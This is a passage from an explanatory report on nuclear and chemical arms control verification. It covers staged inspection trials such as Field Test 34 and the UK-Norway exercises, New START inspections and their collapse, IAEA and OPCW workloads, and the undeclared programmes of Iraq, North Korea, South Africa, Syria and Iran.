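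Inspectors still need to know that the host built the device as designed. The host can deliver several identical units, and the inspectors can choose at random which one to use and which to dismantle. They can't dismantle the one used for the measurement, because its processor has handled secret data.

Suppose the host delivers ten units and has rigged some of them. The trick works only if the inspectors use a rigged unit and dismantle no other rigged ones. If they dismantle one unit, the host's best plan is to rig five, which succeeds 28 percent of the time. If they dismantle five, its best plan is to rig one, and the chance of success falls to 10 percent. This assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged part, which is difficult with a modern chip.

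The British-Norwegian device allowed something similar with its parts. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could check the modules for alterations. Afterwards, they could examine everything except the data processor.

Inspectors can also test the device on calibration sources, which are samples whose contents both sides know. It should show green for the right material and red for the wrong one. A rigged device might pass these tests and give false results afterwards, so it helps if its operator does not know which samples are tests.

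Finally, both sides have to stop anyone from tampering with the device between the check and the measurement, so they lock it away under seals. A host with a state's resources could copy an ordinary seal, so in their exercises the British and Norwegian teams put glitter glue on each one and photographed the pattern. Later they took new photographs and switched between the old and new ones on a screen, which made any change easy to see.

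### Field Test 34: real bombs, fake bombs and a rigged laboratory

The most informative trial took place in 1967, long before anybody had built such devices. The United States had offered to move 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000 kg, with both countries taking the uranium from weapons destroyed under inspection. American officials wanted to know whether such a demonstration would convince anybody and how many secrets it would reveal.

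The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes the test. Over four months, 26 inspectors followed 72 objects through four American nuclear plants. Forty were real weapons due for retirement. The other 32 were fakes made from training weapons and conventional munitions, with some nuclear material inside. Nearly all the inspectors were serving officers with some experience of nuclear weapons or chemistry.

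The organisers gave the teams four levels of access. The table shows how often inspectors judged the objects correctly, and how many classified items the whole exercise exposed at each level.

| What inspectors could do | Real weapons judged correctly | Fakes judged correctly | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh and measure the outside | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also look through access doors and use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 41 |
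| Also take photographs and use neutron and gamma detectors | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also study X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

Inspectors had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for doubting it, so their high scores on real weapons mean little. At the lowest level, they got just under half of their calls right, less than the 56 percent they would have got by calling every object real without looking.

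The scores for fakes depend partly on how the organisers built the fakes. They designed a different type to fail at each of the three upper levels and a fourth type to pass all three, so they expected scores of 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent. Inspectors did better than expected with a Geiger counter and an open door, and worse with X-rays.

Afterwards, five teams from the weapons laboratories judged the same types of object on paper. With the same information, they did no better than the officers. They judged every object correctly only when they had full details of the disassembly, and even then some were only 99 percent sure that the weapons would have exploded with full force. Full access would also have revealed complete designs. Evaluators who scored how much foreign governments could learn gave full access an average of 445 points, compared with 97 for X-rays and 9 for a look at the outside.

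Some secrets got out in ways nobody had planned for. One team picked up a tiny sample of radioactive material in a work area that the plant had already cleaned, and analysis of the sample revealed classified information.

The inspectors did worst in the laboratories, where they checked the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons. Plant staff had orders to cheat. They substituted chemicals while the inspectors watched, tampered with a balance, and adjusted an instrument by remote control so that the uranium seemed to contain 2 percent more of the isotope used in bombs. In one trick, the staff let the inspectors load their own sample onto a filament in the instrument, then remotely heated another filament that carried a different sample.

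The plant staff rigged 187 of the 504 laboratory operations. The inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment broke down or a technician made a mistake. Three professional scientists, each a specialist in one of the techniques, then analysed a set of rigged samples and caught nothing.

Two percent of 60,000 kg is about 1,200 kg of uranium that the United States could have kept. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, so this would be enough for 48.

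The agency concluded that to be reasonably certain the weapons were real, inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process and a laboratory entirely under their own control. An information barrier is meant to avoid the first requirement, because the detector can take a full reading while the inspectors see only a light. But it makes the second more important, since the inspectors now depend on a single box, and the officers in 1967 could not tell when the host had rigged one.

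### Rivals measuring together

The inspectors in Field Test 34 were Americans playing the role of Soviets, but in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet and American scientists worked at each other's nuclear test sites. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic readings taken far away. These estimates were uncertain because the local rock affects how strongly an explosion shakes the ground.

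So each side measured one nuclear explosion close up at the other's site and compared the result with its distant readings. The American explosion, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, had a yield of about 140 kilotons. The host set off each explosion, and the visiting side used it like a calibration source for its distant measurements.

Seismologists had started preparing for a complete test ban even earlier. In 1976, disarmament negotiators in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic records. The group ran large trials of the data exchange in 1984 and 1991 and began another in 1995, before states signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Mayhew and colleagues note that much of its monitoring system operates today, even though the treaty has never entered into force.

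This was an easier case than warheads because seismic records reveal few military secrets and earthquakes gave the group a constant supply of events that no participant had staged.

### Britain and Norway rehearse a dismantlement

In June 2009, British and Norwegian teams acted out the dismantlement of one nuclear bomb. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state scrapping its last ten bombs. Britain played the inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". Swapping roles kept real British secrets out of the exercise. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium core.

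The inspectors tried to keep track of the core from beginning to end. They swept the dismantlement area with gamma and neutron detectors to make sure it held no hidden material, and then sealed it. After each stage, they used the information barrier to check the container that was supposed to hold the core, and then sealed the container. They checked every other container with ordinary detectors before it left, in case somebody was smuggling the core out.

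The barrier showed green all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process, and Torland was satisfied that it had protected its secrets.

But Norway and the United Kingdom found that nothing in the exercise could prove the object was the declared type of bomb in the first place. They call this the initialisation problem. If Torland had started with a fake, the inspectors could have followed it perfectly from the first container to the final store. Serial numbers and paperwork helped only a little, because Torland had supplied those too.

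The teams also only pretended to authenticate the equipment, and the host supplied everything they used inside the secure area. Seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. Torland covered some tools that it needed for the work, so the inspectors could not seal them or rule out that something was hidden underneath. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

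A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went less smoothly. This time Britain was the host, with instructions to put security first and volunteer no information. The Norwegian inspectors came to get to know a storage building and plan how to monitor it. They received no building plans, and the host would not discuss how it had made the weapon containers. They left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process or where someone might divert material, and they had no suitable plan for using the detector.

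A host can follow the rules and still reveal so little that inspectors learn almost nothing. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the two sides should agree on detailed procedures well before any visit, because inspectors can't rely on the host to stay helpful.

Meanwhile, the engineers moved from testing the information barrier on cobalt to testing it on plutonium. In 2012 they used samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then modified the barrier to improve its accuracy. In 2014 they tested the new version on internationally recognised standard samples. It could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was weapons-grade, but they still called it a research tool.

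One unsolved problem was how to interpret a result when nobody outside the host country knows what is in the container. If a barrier wrongly showed red for one real warhead in 100, an honest state with 500 warheads would get about five red lights. Inspectors would need a rule for such results that a cheater could not exploit.

### Menzingen: showing that nothing is there

Negotiators could avoid much of this difficulty by banning warheads from certain places. If everything at a site is supposed to be non-nuclear, the host has no warhead there to protect, and inspectors need only show that an object is not a nuclear weapon. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) proposes this for shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which the United States had about 230 and Russia an estimated 1,800. Both countries would move these weapons to central storage, away from the aircraft and missiles that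 carry them.

On 8 March 2023, the UN's disarmament research institute tried out such an inspection at a former air defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland, which the Swiss army provided. The organisers had bought commercial satellite images and, according to the Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment*, used them to check that nothing left the site while the inspectors were on their way. The inspectors compared the buildings with a site diagram, looked inside storage buildings and measured suspicious containers.

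Four of these containers stood in separate bunkers. Two held radioactive sources and two were empty, and the inspectors did not know which were which. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) reports the results below. New START's neutron test can't detect a weapon that contains only uranium, so the teams also used a gamma-ray detector.

| Measurement | Contents | Result | Alarm above |
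|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons | Californium source | 4,485 counts | 28 |
| Neutrons | Empty | 45 counts | 28 |
| Gamma rays, uranium range | Depleted uranium | 1,744 counts | 52 |
| Gamma rays, plutonium range | Empty | 130 counts above background | 146 |

The inspectors detected both sources easily. But the first empty container set off a false alarm, and the second came close to causing another.

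Neutrons from the californium in the bunker next door had passed through the wall and caused the false alarm. Measuring the background inside the bunker would have accounted for them, but the inspectors could not move the container out of the way, so they measured it outside. When the team returned after removing the sources, they measured an average of 1.5 counts in the same bunker. For the gamma-ray measurement, the inspectors had pointed the detector at a wall to measure the background and then at the doors for the inspection. The background was probably slightly different in the two directions.

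Lepowsky and colleagues point out that a cheating host could exploit the same weakness in reverse, by hiding a radioactive source nearby during the background measurement and removing it before the inspectors measured the container. Under the New START formula, raising the background from 13 counts to 100 would raise the alarm level from 28 to 140, so a container that gave off 100 counts would pass. A host could also take weapons apart and store the nuclear components in spaces too small for inspectors to enter.

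Podvig says the experiment showed that this approach is viable. It did show that a team could carry out the steps in a day at a real military site. But the organisers left out authentication and the checks on whether the detectors worked, on the grounds that others had already tested them extensively. At least for warhead inspections, that seems to overstate how much testing had been done, since the British and Norwegian teams had also skipped authentication.

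### Trials without a determined cheat

Of these trials, only Field Test 34 had a host with orders to cheat, and inspectors did worst in it. In 2009, the British and Norwegian teams noticed several moments when Torland could have diverted material or faked a measurement. They doubted that a real host would dare, because it could not have planned for these moments and they were unlikely to recur. But a state that runs its own weapons plant has years to create such opportunities, and the same teams warned that, given time, a host could exploit any weakness in the seals.

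Staged trials can't settle this argument, because participants who are caught face no serious consequences, while a government caught cheating might face sanctions or an arms race. Real cheats may therefore be more cautious than the staff in the 1967 trial, but they may also be much better prepared.

Podvig argues that inspections rarely, if ever, uncover a violation directly, and that the most reliable sign of one has been an unwillingness to cooperate. If so, most trials omit the most important evidence, because the organisers decide in advance how helpful the host will be. That evidence can also be ambiguous. In the 2010 exercise, the British hosts were unhelpful even though they had nothing to hide.

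The participants' confidence is a poor guide too. Hosts and inspectors grew friendlier during the week in 2009, and the inspectors ended it with high confidence in equipment that they had never authenticated. In their later work with King's College London, Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish confidence, which rests on evidence, from trust, which rests on beliefs about the other side's motives, and warn that people can mistake one for the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* also reports that confidence was easy to disrupt in an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, even though the two countries are close allies.

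Failures in a staged trial are better evidence than successes. Seals that peel off a wall in a friendly exercise will also peel off in a hostile inspection, but a successful trial shows only that the procedure works when nobody is trying to defeat it.

The sampling calculations therefore lack a reliable figure for how often inspectors recognise a false item. In the earlier example, opening 42 of the 200 containers gave a 90 percent chance of exposing the false declaration. If inspectors recognised rigged items only as often as they did in the laboratories in 1967, the chance would be about 8 percent.

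## The routine record: inspections at declared sites

American and Russian inspectors visited each other's real missile bases for nine years under New START, whereas staged trials last for days or weeks. According to the State Department, the two countries carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the treaty.

### New START while the inspectors came

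The treaty allowed the two sides a combined 36 inspections a year, or 324 over the nine years before the pandemic, so they used almost the whole quota. The notifications averaged nearly six a day over about twelve years. These updates kept the declared inventory current, so a host could not easily blame late paperwork for a missile in the wrong place.

Both governments kept the inspection reports and the joint commission's talks confidential, so the public knows little about the discrepancies inspectors raised or how escorts explained them. The State Department did publish its overall verdict, and every year through 2021 it found that Russia was complying.

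The longest public dispute was about American weapons. To get under the limits, the United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines and converted some B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons, then stopped counting those tubes and bombers. From 2018 Russia complained that it could not confirm these changes were permanent. The United States replied that it had followed the treaty, and the commission had not settled the matter when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

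The two sides disagreed about how hard a conversion had to be to undo, so more inspections would not have helped much. Later events gave the Russian complaint some support. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that the United States could reopen the submarine tubes, and that a July 2025 law set aside $62 million for conversion work after 1 March 2026. The work would probably take several months, if not years.

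### After the inspections stopped

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The two sides kept exchanging data for a while. When the United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from traveling. That November, Russia postponed a meeting of the joint commission.

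President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He said that Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and flight-test information, and the United States then withheld its own. Russia's conditions for returning were unrelated to what inspectors had found. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia wanted an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of France and Britain in arms control talks.

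The US government went on judging Russian compliance each year, with less and less to go on.

| Year | Inspections | Data and notifications | US judgment of Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Complying |
| 2021 | No | Yes | Complying |
| 2022 | No | Yes | Not complying, because it refused inspections |
| 2023 | No | Stopped in February | Not complying, but no large-scale activity above the limits |
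| 2024 | No | No | Not complying, and may have gone slightly over the warhead limit |

The State Department judged that Russia was "probably close" to the limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this judgment came from national technical means, such as satellites. Satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, which Type One inspections were meant to check.

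The doubt also concerned a very small margin. In its last published declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. An outside estimate with an error of even 20 warheads either way could not have distinguished that number from a violation. To exceed the limit while the treaty was working normally, Russia would have had to report a total above 1,550 or give a false number for particular missiles, any of which inspectors could have opened.

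The loss of inspections may not have caused all of the doubt shown in the table. Russia may have added some warheads in 2024, when relations were far worse than in 2019, and that would explain part of the change in the American judgment. But without inspections, Washington could no longer tell a real excess from an error in its own estimate.

The uncertainty matters more because both countries can add warheads to missiles they already have. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could put about 400 more on its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 more on its submarines. The United States could double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles and realistically add 400 to 500 on its submarines, though this would take many months or longer. With no inspectors to count warheads, planners on each side are likely to assume the worst about the other.

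New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one more year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, quotes the Russian foreign minister telling parliament six days after the treaty expired that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. Axios reported that negotiators had discussed an informal six-month deal, but a senior American official said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Neither side now has an agreed way to check whether the other is keeping to the limits.

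The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but far too little, because the same three countries have held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. No negotiations were under way as of December. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026). He added that the summit might bring detailed discussion closer.

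A dispute over nuclear testing shows a similar problem under a treaty whose inspections never began. In February 2026, American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test. The organisation that runs the test ban treaty's monitoring network said its sensors had detected two very small seismic events on 22 June 2020, twelve seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the organisation could not determine their cause with confidence. The Arms Control Association reports that the treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such cases, but only once it enters into force.

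### A year at the IAEA and the OPCW

The two international inspectorates have kept working on a larger scale. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The average was about 11 days per location, but plants that handle plutonium take far more and a small store of material may take almost none.

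These organisations are small for the size of their task. The IAEA spends somewhat more than €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards. The OPCW has about 500 staff and spends roughly €80 million a year in total.

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state from its results. The fullest breakdown is for 2024, when 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of them. It drew no conclusion for the 15 states with the outdated small quantities protocol. For the remaining states, about 90 or half the total, it could conclude only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use.

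The number of states with the broader conclusion was again 75 for 2025. A state that has accepted the Additional Protocol may still wait for the conclusion because the evaluation takes years or because inspectors cannot reach some of its material. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), for example, Ukraine did not get the conclusion because conditions outside its control kept the IAEA from verifying some declared material, even though the agency found nothing that pointed to a weapons programme.

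The IAEA did not draw even the narrower conclusion for all of Iran's declared material. After military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors had no access to the damaged facilities for almost a year, and the IAEA (2026) told its Board that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) notes that this material includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Iran had enriched it to about 60 percent, so it contains some 260 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities.

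Iran had declared this uranium, and inspectors had measured it. Their measurements were still good evidence of what Iran had in June 2025, but they could not show where the uranium was a year later. If inspectors get back in, they will have to find and remeasure it instead of just checking seals. Some of it may be under rubble, which would make it hard to tell a loss from a theft.

The OPCW planned 200 inspections a year of chemical industry sites for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic. Most industry inspections go to plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so inspectors reach only a small share in any year.

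The OPCW's work on declared weapons left much firmer evidence than its factory inspections did. Its inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the entire declared stockpile. Inspectors who watch a state destroy a tonne of mustard gas know that it is gone, but finding nothing wrong at a paint factory is evidence only about that factory at the time of the visit.

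### Few violations, several explanations

In nine years of New START inspections, neither government publicly accused the other of putting more warheads on a missile than it had declared. That record would look much the same whether neither wanted to cheat, one was tempted but expected to get caught, or one cheated in a way the inspectors missed.

The inspection record makes some kinds of cheating unlikely. Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles and had secretly put an extra warhead on 20 of them. If American inspectors counted the warheads on ten randomly chosen missiles a year and always noticed an extra one, they would have had a 40 percent chance of catching Russia in the first year and a 99 percent chance over nine years. If Russia had overloaded only four missiles, the chances would have been about 10 percent in the first year and 60 percent over nine years. The real chances were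 somewhat lower, because some Type One inspections went to bomber bases.

So nine clean years are good evidence against large and lasting cheating on deployed missiles. They are weak evidence against a handful of extra warheads, and even weaker against a violation that lasted only a few months. They are no evidence about missiles that Russia kept away from every declared site.

It is harder to tell whether Russia complied out of honesty or because inspections deterred it, since that depends on what it would have done without them. The halt in inspections in 2020 was an accidental test. The United States saw no large-scale breach of the limits in the following years, which suggests that inspections were not the only thing restraining Russia. One explanation, from the Federation of American Scientists, is that both countries had planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would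 exceed the treaty's limits, so Russia had little immediate use for a bigger force.

This was a poor test of inspections, though, because the United States kept watching by satellite and Russia went on reporting its forces until 2023. Russia also had reason to fear that if it exceeded the limit, the United States would load its own spare warheads. Inspections may have mattered much more in the treaty's early years, when they could show each side that the other's declarations were reliable. And if Russia did exceed the limit in 2024, deterrence may have weakened only after both inspections and data reporting had stopped.

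States choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol, and a government with nothing to hide gives up less by accepting it. The 75 states with the broader conclusion may therefore have been unusually honest to begin with. Many of the 191 states in the IAEA's figures also have hardly any nuclear material, so counting all states equally makes the system look more successful than its results in the few difficult countries suggest.

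No one can calculate a detection rate from routine inspections alone, because no one knows how many violations the inspectors missed. The organisers of the 1967 trial could calculate one because they knew which laboratory operations the plant staff had rigged. If an agency makes 1,000 routine visits and finds two violations, there may have been only two in total, or there may have been fifty. More visits using the same methods would not settle this. The agency would need independent evidence, such as a defector's account or documents captured after a war.

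Refusals are easier to observe. The United States formally found Russia in violation of New START because Russia turned inspectors away and later withheld its data, not because an inspector had counted too many warheads. This fits Podvig's view that unwillingness to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of a violation, although here the refusal was itself the violation and did not show that Russia was hiding extra warheads. For 2023, the State Department still saw no large-scale breach of the limits.

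## Case histories: what states left undeclared

After a lost war, a stolen archive or a change of government, outsiders can sometimes compare a state's declaration with what it really had. Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran had all left things out of their declarations. South Africa let inspectors go almost anywhere, and their checks supported its accounts.

### Iraq: secret work on an inspected site

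Iraq declared its nuclear facilities to the IAEA under a 1972 agreement. The list of them in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, begins with two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. Inspectors visited for years and reported nothing wrong.

The IAEA said the declared places took up little more than a quarter of Tuwaitha. Escorts took visitors to only two or three facilities, according to an inspector's account published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high surrounded the site. They protected it from air attack, a real danger after Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, but also blocked the inspectors' view.

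The inspection rules allowed Iraq to keep inspectors out of the other buildings, because routine visits covered only agreed strategic points. Iraq broke its agreement by not declaring the nuclear material it used there.

Newspapers had speculated about a secret Iraqi programme, but the IAEA had no hard information until Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council made Iraq accept much wider inspections as a condition of the ceasefire, and governments began passing edited intelligence to the inspectors. Some of it misdirected them. According to the IAEA, one of the team's first objectives was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. Iraq did have one, but its largest effort used electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend the paths of light and heavy uranium atoms by different amounts. Few analysts were looking for this method because the United States had abandoned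 it after using it for its first bomb.

In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted the programme, which had been running for about ten years. The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the inspectors, as saying that most of the secret development work had taken place in a part of Tuwaitha that no safeguards inspector had ever visited. Iraq had also built separation plants at Tarmiya and Al Sharqat and a weapons development site at Al Atheer, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

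Even with very wide access, inspectors needed seven more years to piece together a coherent account, because Iraq kept understating what it had done. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to a farm, supposedly his family's. The IAEA reported that the buildings there held more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents and other material. According to conclusions published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, by December 1998 the agency saw no key nuclear disarmament issues outstanding.

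Iraq had also planned to divert uranium that it had declared. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* lists about 26 kg of highly enriched uranium in fresh or lightly used reactor fuel, which contained somewhat less than one significant quantity. Iraq later admitted that it had intended to divert all of it after the routine inspection of November 1990, when it could expect some months without another inspection. A cheater in the inspection games described earlier behaves the same way. Bombing damaged the necessary equipment before Iraq could carry out the plan, and the IAEA found that no safeguarded fuel had gone missing. The IAEA's accounts were therefore accurate, but they would not have revealed the plan in advance.

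After a decade of false declarations, Iraq also found it hard to convince anyone when it truthfully declared in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons left. The American and British governments treated this as another lie and invaded in March 2003. Their search teams later found no stockpiles or active nuclear programme.

### How Iraq changed safeguards

The IAEA's Board began with powers the agency already had. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared places. It also set an earlier deadline for reporting new plants. Under the old rule, states normally had to supply design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time a plant might be nearly finished. Under the new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, they have to report a plant as soon as they decide to build it.

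In 1993 the agency started a wider review, called Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to take two years. The review led to environmental sampling and to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places. According to Baker, Iraq's near success persuaded governments to accept these changes.

The IAEA has argued that if inspectors had held such powers in 1991, Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work at Tuwaitha. That seems right for Tuwaitha, since inspectors could have asked to enter any building there and wiped the walls to test for uranium particles. It is less clear that these powers would have prevented the work at Tarmiya and Al Sharqat, because Iraq had not declared them as nuclear sites and inspectors would have needed a reason to go there. The IAEA thinks that information from other governments and published sources could have supplied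 one.

### North Korea: plutonium of the wrong age

North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory in May 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, and said it had separated all the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in one operation at its Yongbyon nuclear centre in 1990.

Inspectors collected samples of the plutonium and the waste and wiped surfaces inside the plant. Laboratories can work out when somebody separated plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. Half of the plutonium-241 decays in 14.3 years, so after *t* years the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is

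2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

This gives about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had told the truth, all the samples would have given the same date. Instead, they pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium North Korea had presented as the product.

These results showed that the declared history was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. Inspectors could have estimated the amount from the rest of the waste. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores and that North Korea had tried to disguise. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea called them military sites and refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The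 IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, 11 months after the first declaration.

Inspectors could also have checked the reactor's fuel rods, which would show how long each had been inside and whether North Korea had replaced the core earlier. In 1994 North Korea removed the rods without letting inspectors select and set aside the ones they needed, which destroyed much of that evidence. A deal with the United States that October froze the plants under IAEA monitoring but postponed the questions about the past. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The IAEA never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992. American intelligence agencies thought it might be enough for one or two bombs.

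Of all the nuclear cases, North Korea's is the strongest evidence for the value of sampling at declared sites. Inspectors had no right to search the country freely, but a few dust samples showed within months that the declaration was false. North Korea probably didn't know how much the samples would reveal. A state today could learn that from this case and avoid the same mistake.

### South Africa: checking a state that wanted to be believed

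South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret while it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It took them apart, joined the treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. The inventory included the highly enriched uranium from the bombs but did not mention that the bombs had existed. South Africa had no obligation to declare weapons that no longer existed, so its inventory could leave them out and still be complete under the rules.

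President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear bombs in March 1993. Other countries had suspected a weapons programme for many years. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a site in the Kalahari Desert that South Africa was preparing for nuclear tests.

The IAEA's members had asked it to check whether South Africa's inventory was complete, and the government told inspectors they could go anywhere at any time, within reason. The inspectors interviewed staff, visited former weapons buildings and watched South Africa make the Kalahari test shafts unusable. They also received years of operating records from the plant that had enriched the uranium.

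Inspectors used the records to calculate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made. They drew up a material balance for uranium-235 alone, comparing the amount fed into the plant with the amounts in the enriched product and in the leftover uranium, known as tails.

For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contain about 710 kg of uranium-235. If the tails still hold 450 kg, the product should hold 260 kg, and a state that declared only 200 kg would have to account for the other 60 kg. Because there is so much tails material, an error of just 0.02 percentage points in its enrichment would shift the answer by about 20 kg, most of a significant quantity.

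The amounts South Africa declared did not at first appear to match what the plant could have produced. After taking more measurements and studying the daily records, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the two were consistent. It also acknowledged that the completeness of a declaration is inherently difficult to verify in a country that has run a large nuclear programme for a long time. It was 2010 before the agency concluded that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use, 19 years after the country joined the treaty.

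South Africa had also destroyed most of its weapon design documents before it revealed the programme, so inspectors had to rely partly on interviews to reconstruct it. Outsiders can't judge the investigation in much detail. According to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, only very general summaries are available of the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and none of these was a normal inspection in the legal sense because inspectors worked under special mandates. The South African case therefore shows how well inspectors can do when a government wants to clear its name, but it is weak evidence of what they could achieve on an ordinary visit.

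### Syria: 13 years on one declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria declared 27 production facilities and, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries destroyed the chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of every declared production facility.

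OPCW staff soon found that Syria's declaration was inconsistent. In 2014 they set up a special team, which compared Syria's documents with samples, interviews and visits. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the staff have raised 26 issues since then and resolved only seven. The unresolved issues involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

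Later attacks also contradicted the declaration. OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017, nearly three years after the last of the declared chemicals left the country. Either Syria had kept some back or it had made more. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended some of its rights under the treaty. Bashar al-Assad's government also refused a visa to one of the team's experts, which delayed further talks for years.

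Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let the OPCW investigate. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of the 100 or more suspected locations that Syria had never declared, dug up barrels containing chemical agents, and received tens of boxes of documents. That month they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs, rockets and other munitions in the northern coastal and central areas.

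Arab News reports that Syria's new government corrected the country's declaration in June by adding a production facility, two storage facilities and some munitions. In August, inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs. In early November, inspectors identified more equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

These finds prove that the 2013 declaration was badly incomplete, but the 100 locations were not necessarily all hidden factories. The OPCW said in May that at least four of the locations it had visited might have required declaration. That number may rise as laboratories analyse more samples, although a store emptied in 2015 may now be hard to tell from any other shed.

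Some evidence is already missing. In one case, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria told the OPCW about them. Syria's foreign minister has said that land mines block some sites and that Assad's officials hid or destroyed records. The new government has little reason to protect Assad's secrets, but it may not know all of them.

### Iran: from undeclared sites to missing uranium

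An Iranian opposition group in exile revealed two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, in August 2002. The older reporting rule had allowed Iran to start building both without telling the IAEA, but inspectors then found that Iran had imported and processed uranium without declaring it. Their swabs also picked up highly enriched uranium on centrifuge parts, though this finding was partly misleading because many of the particles had come with second-hand equipment from Pakistan.

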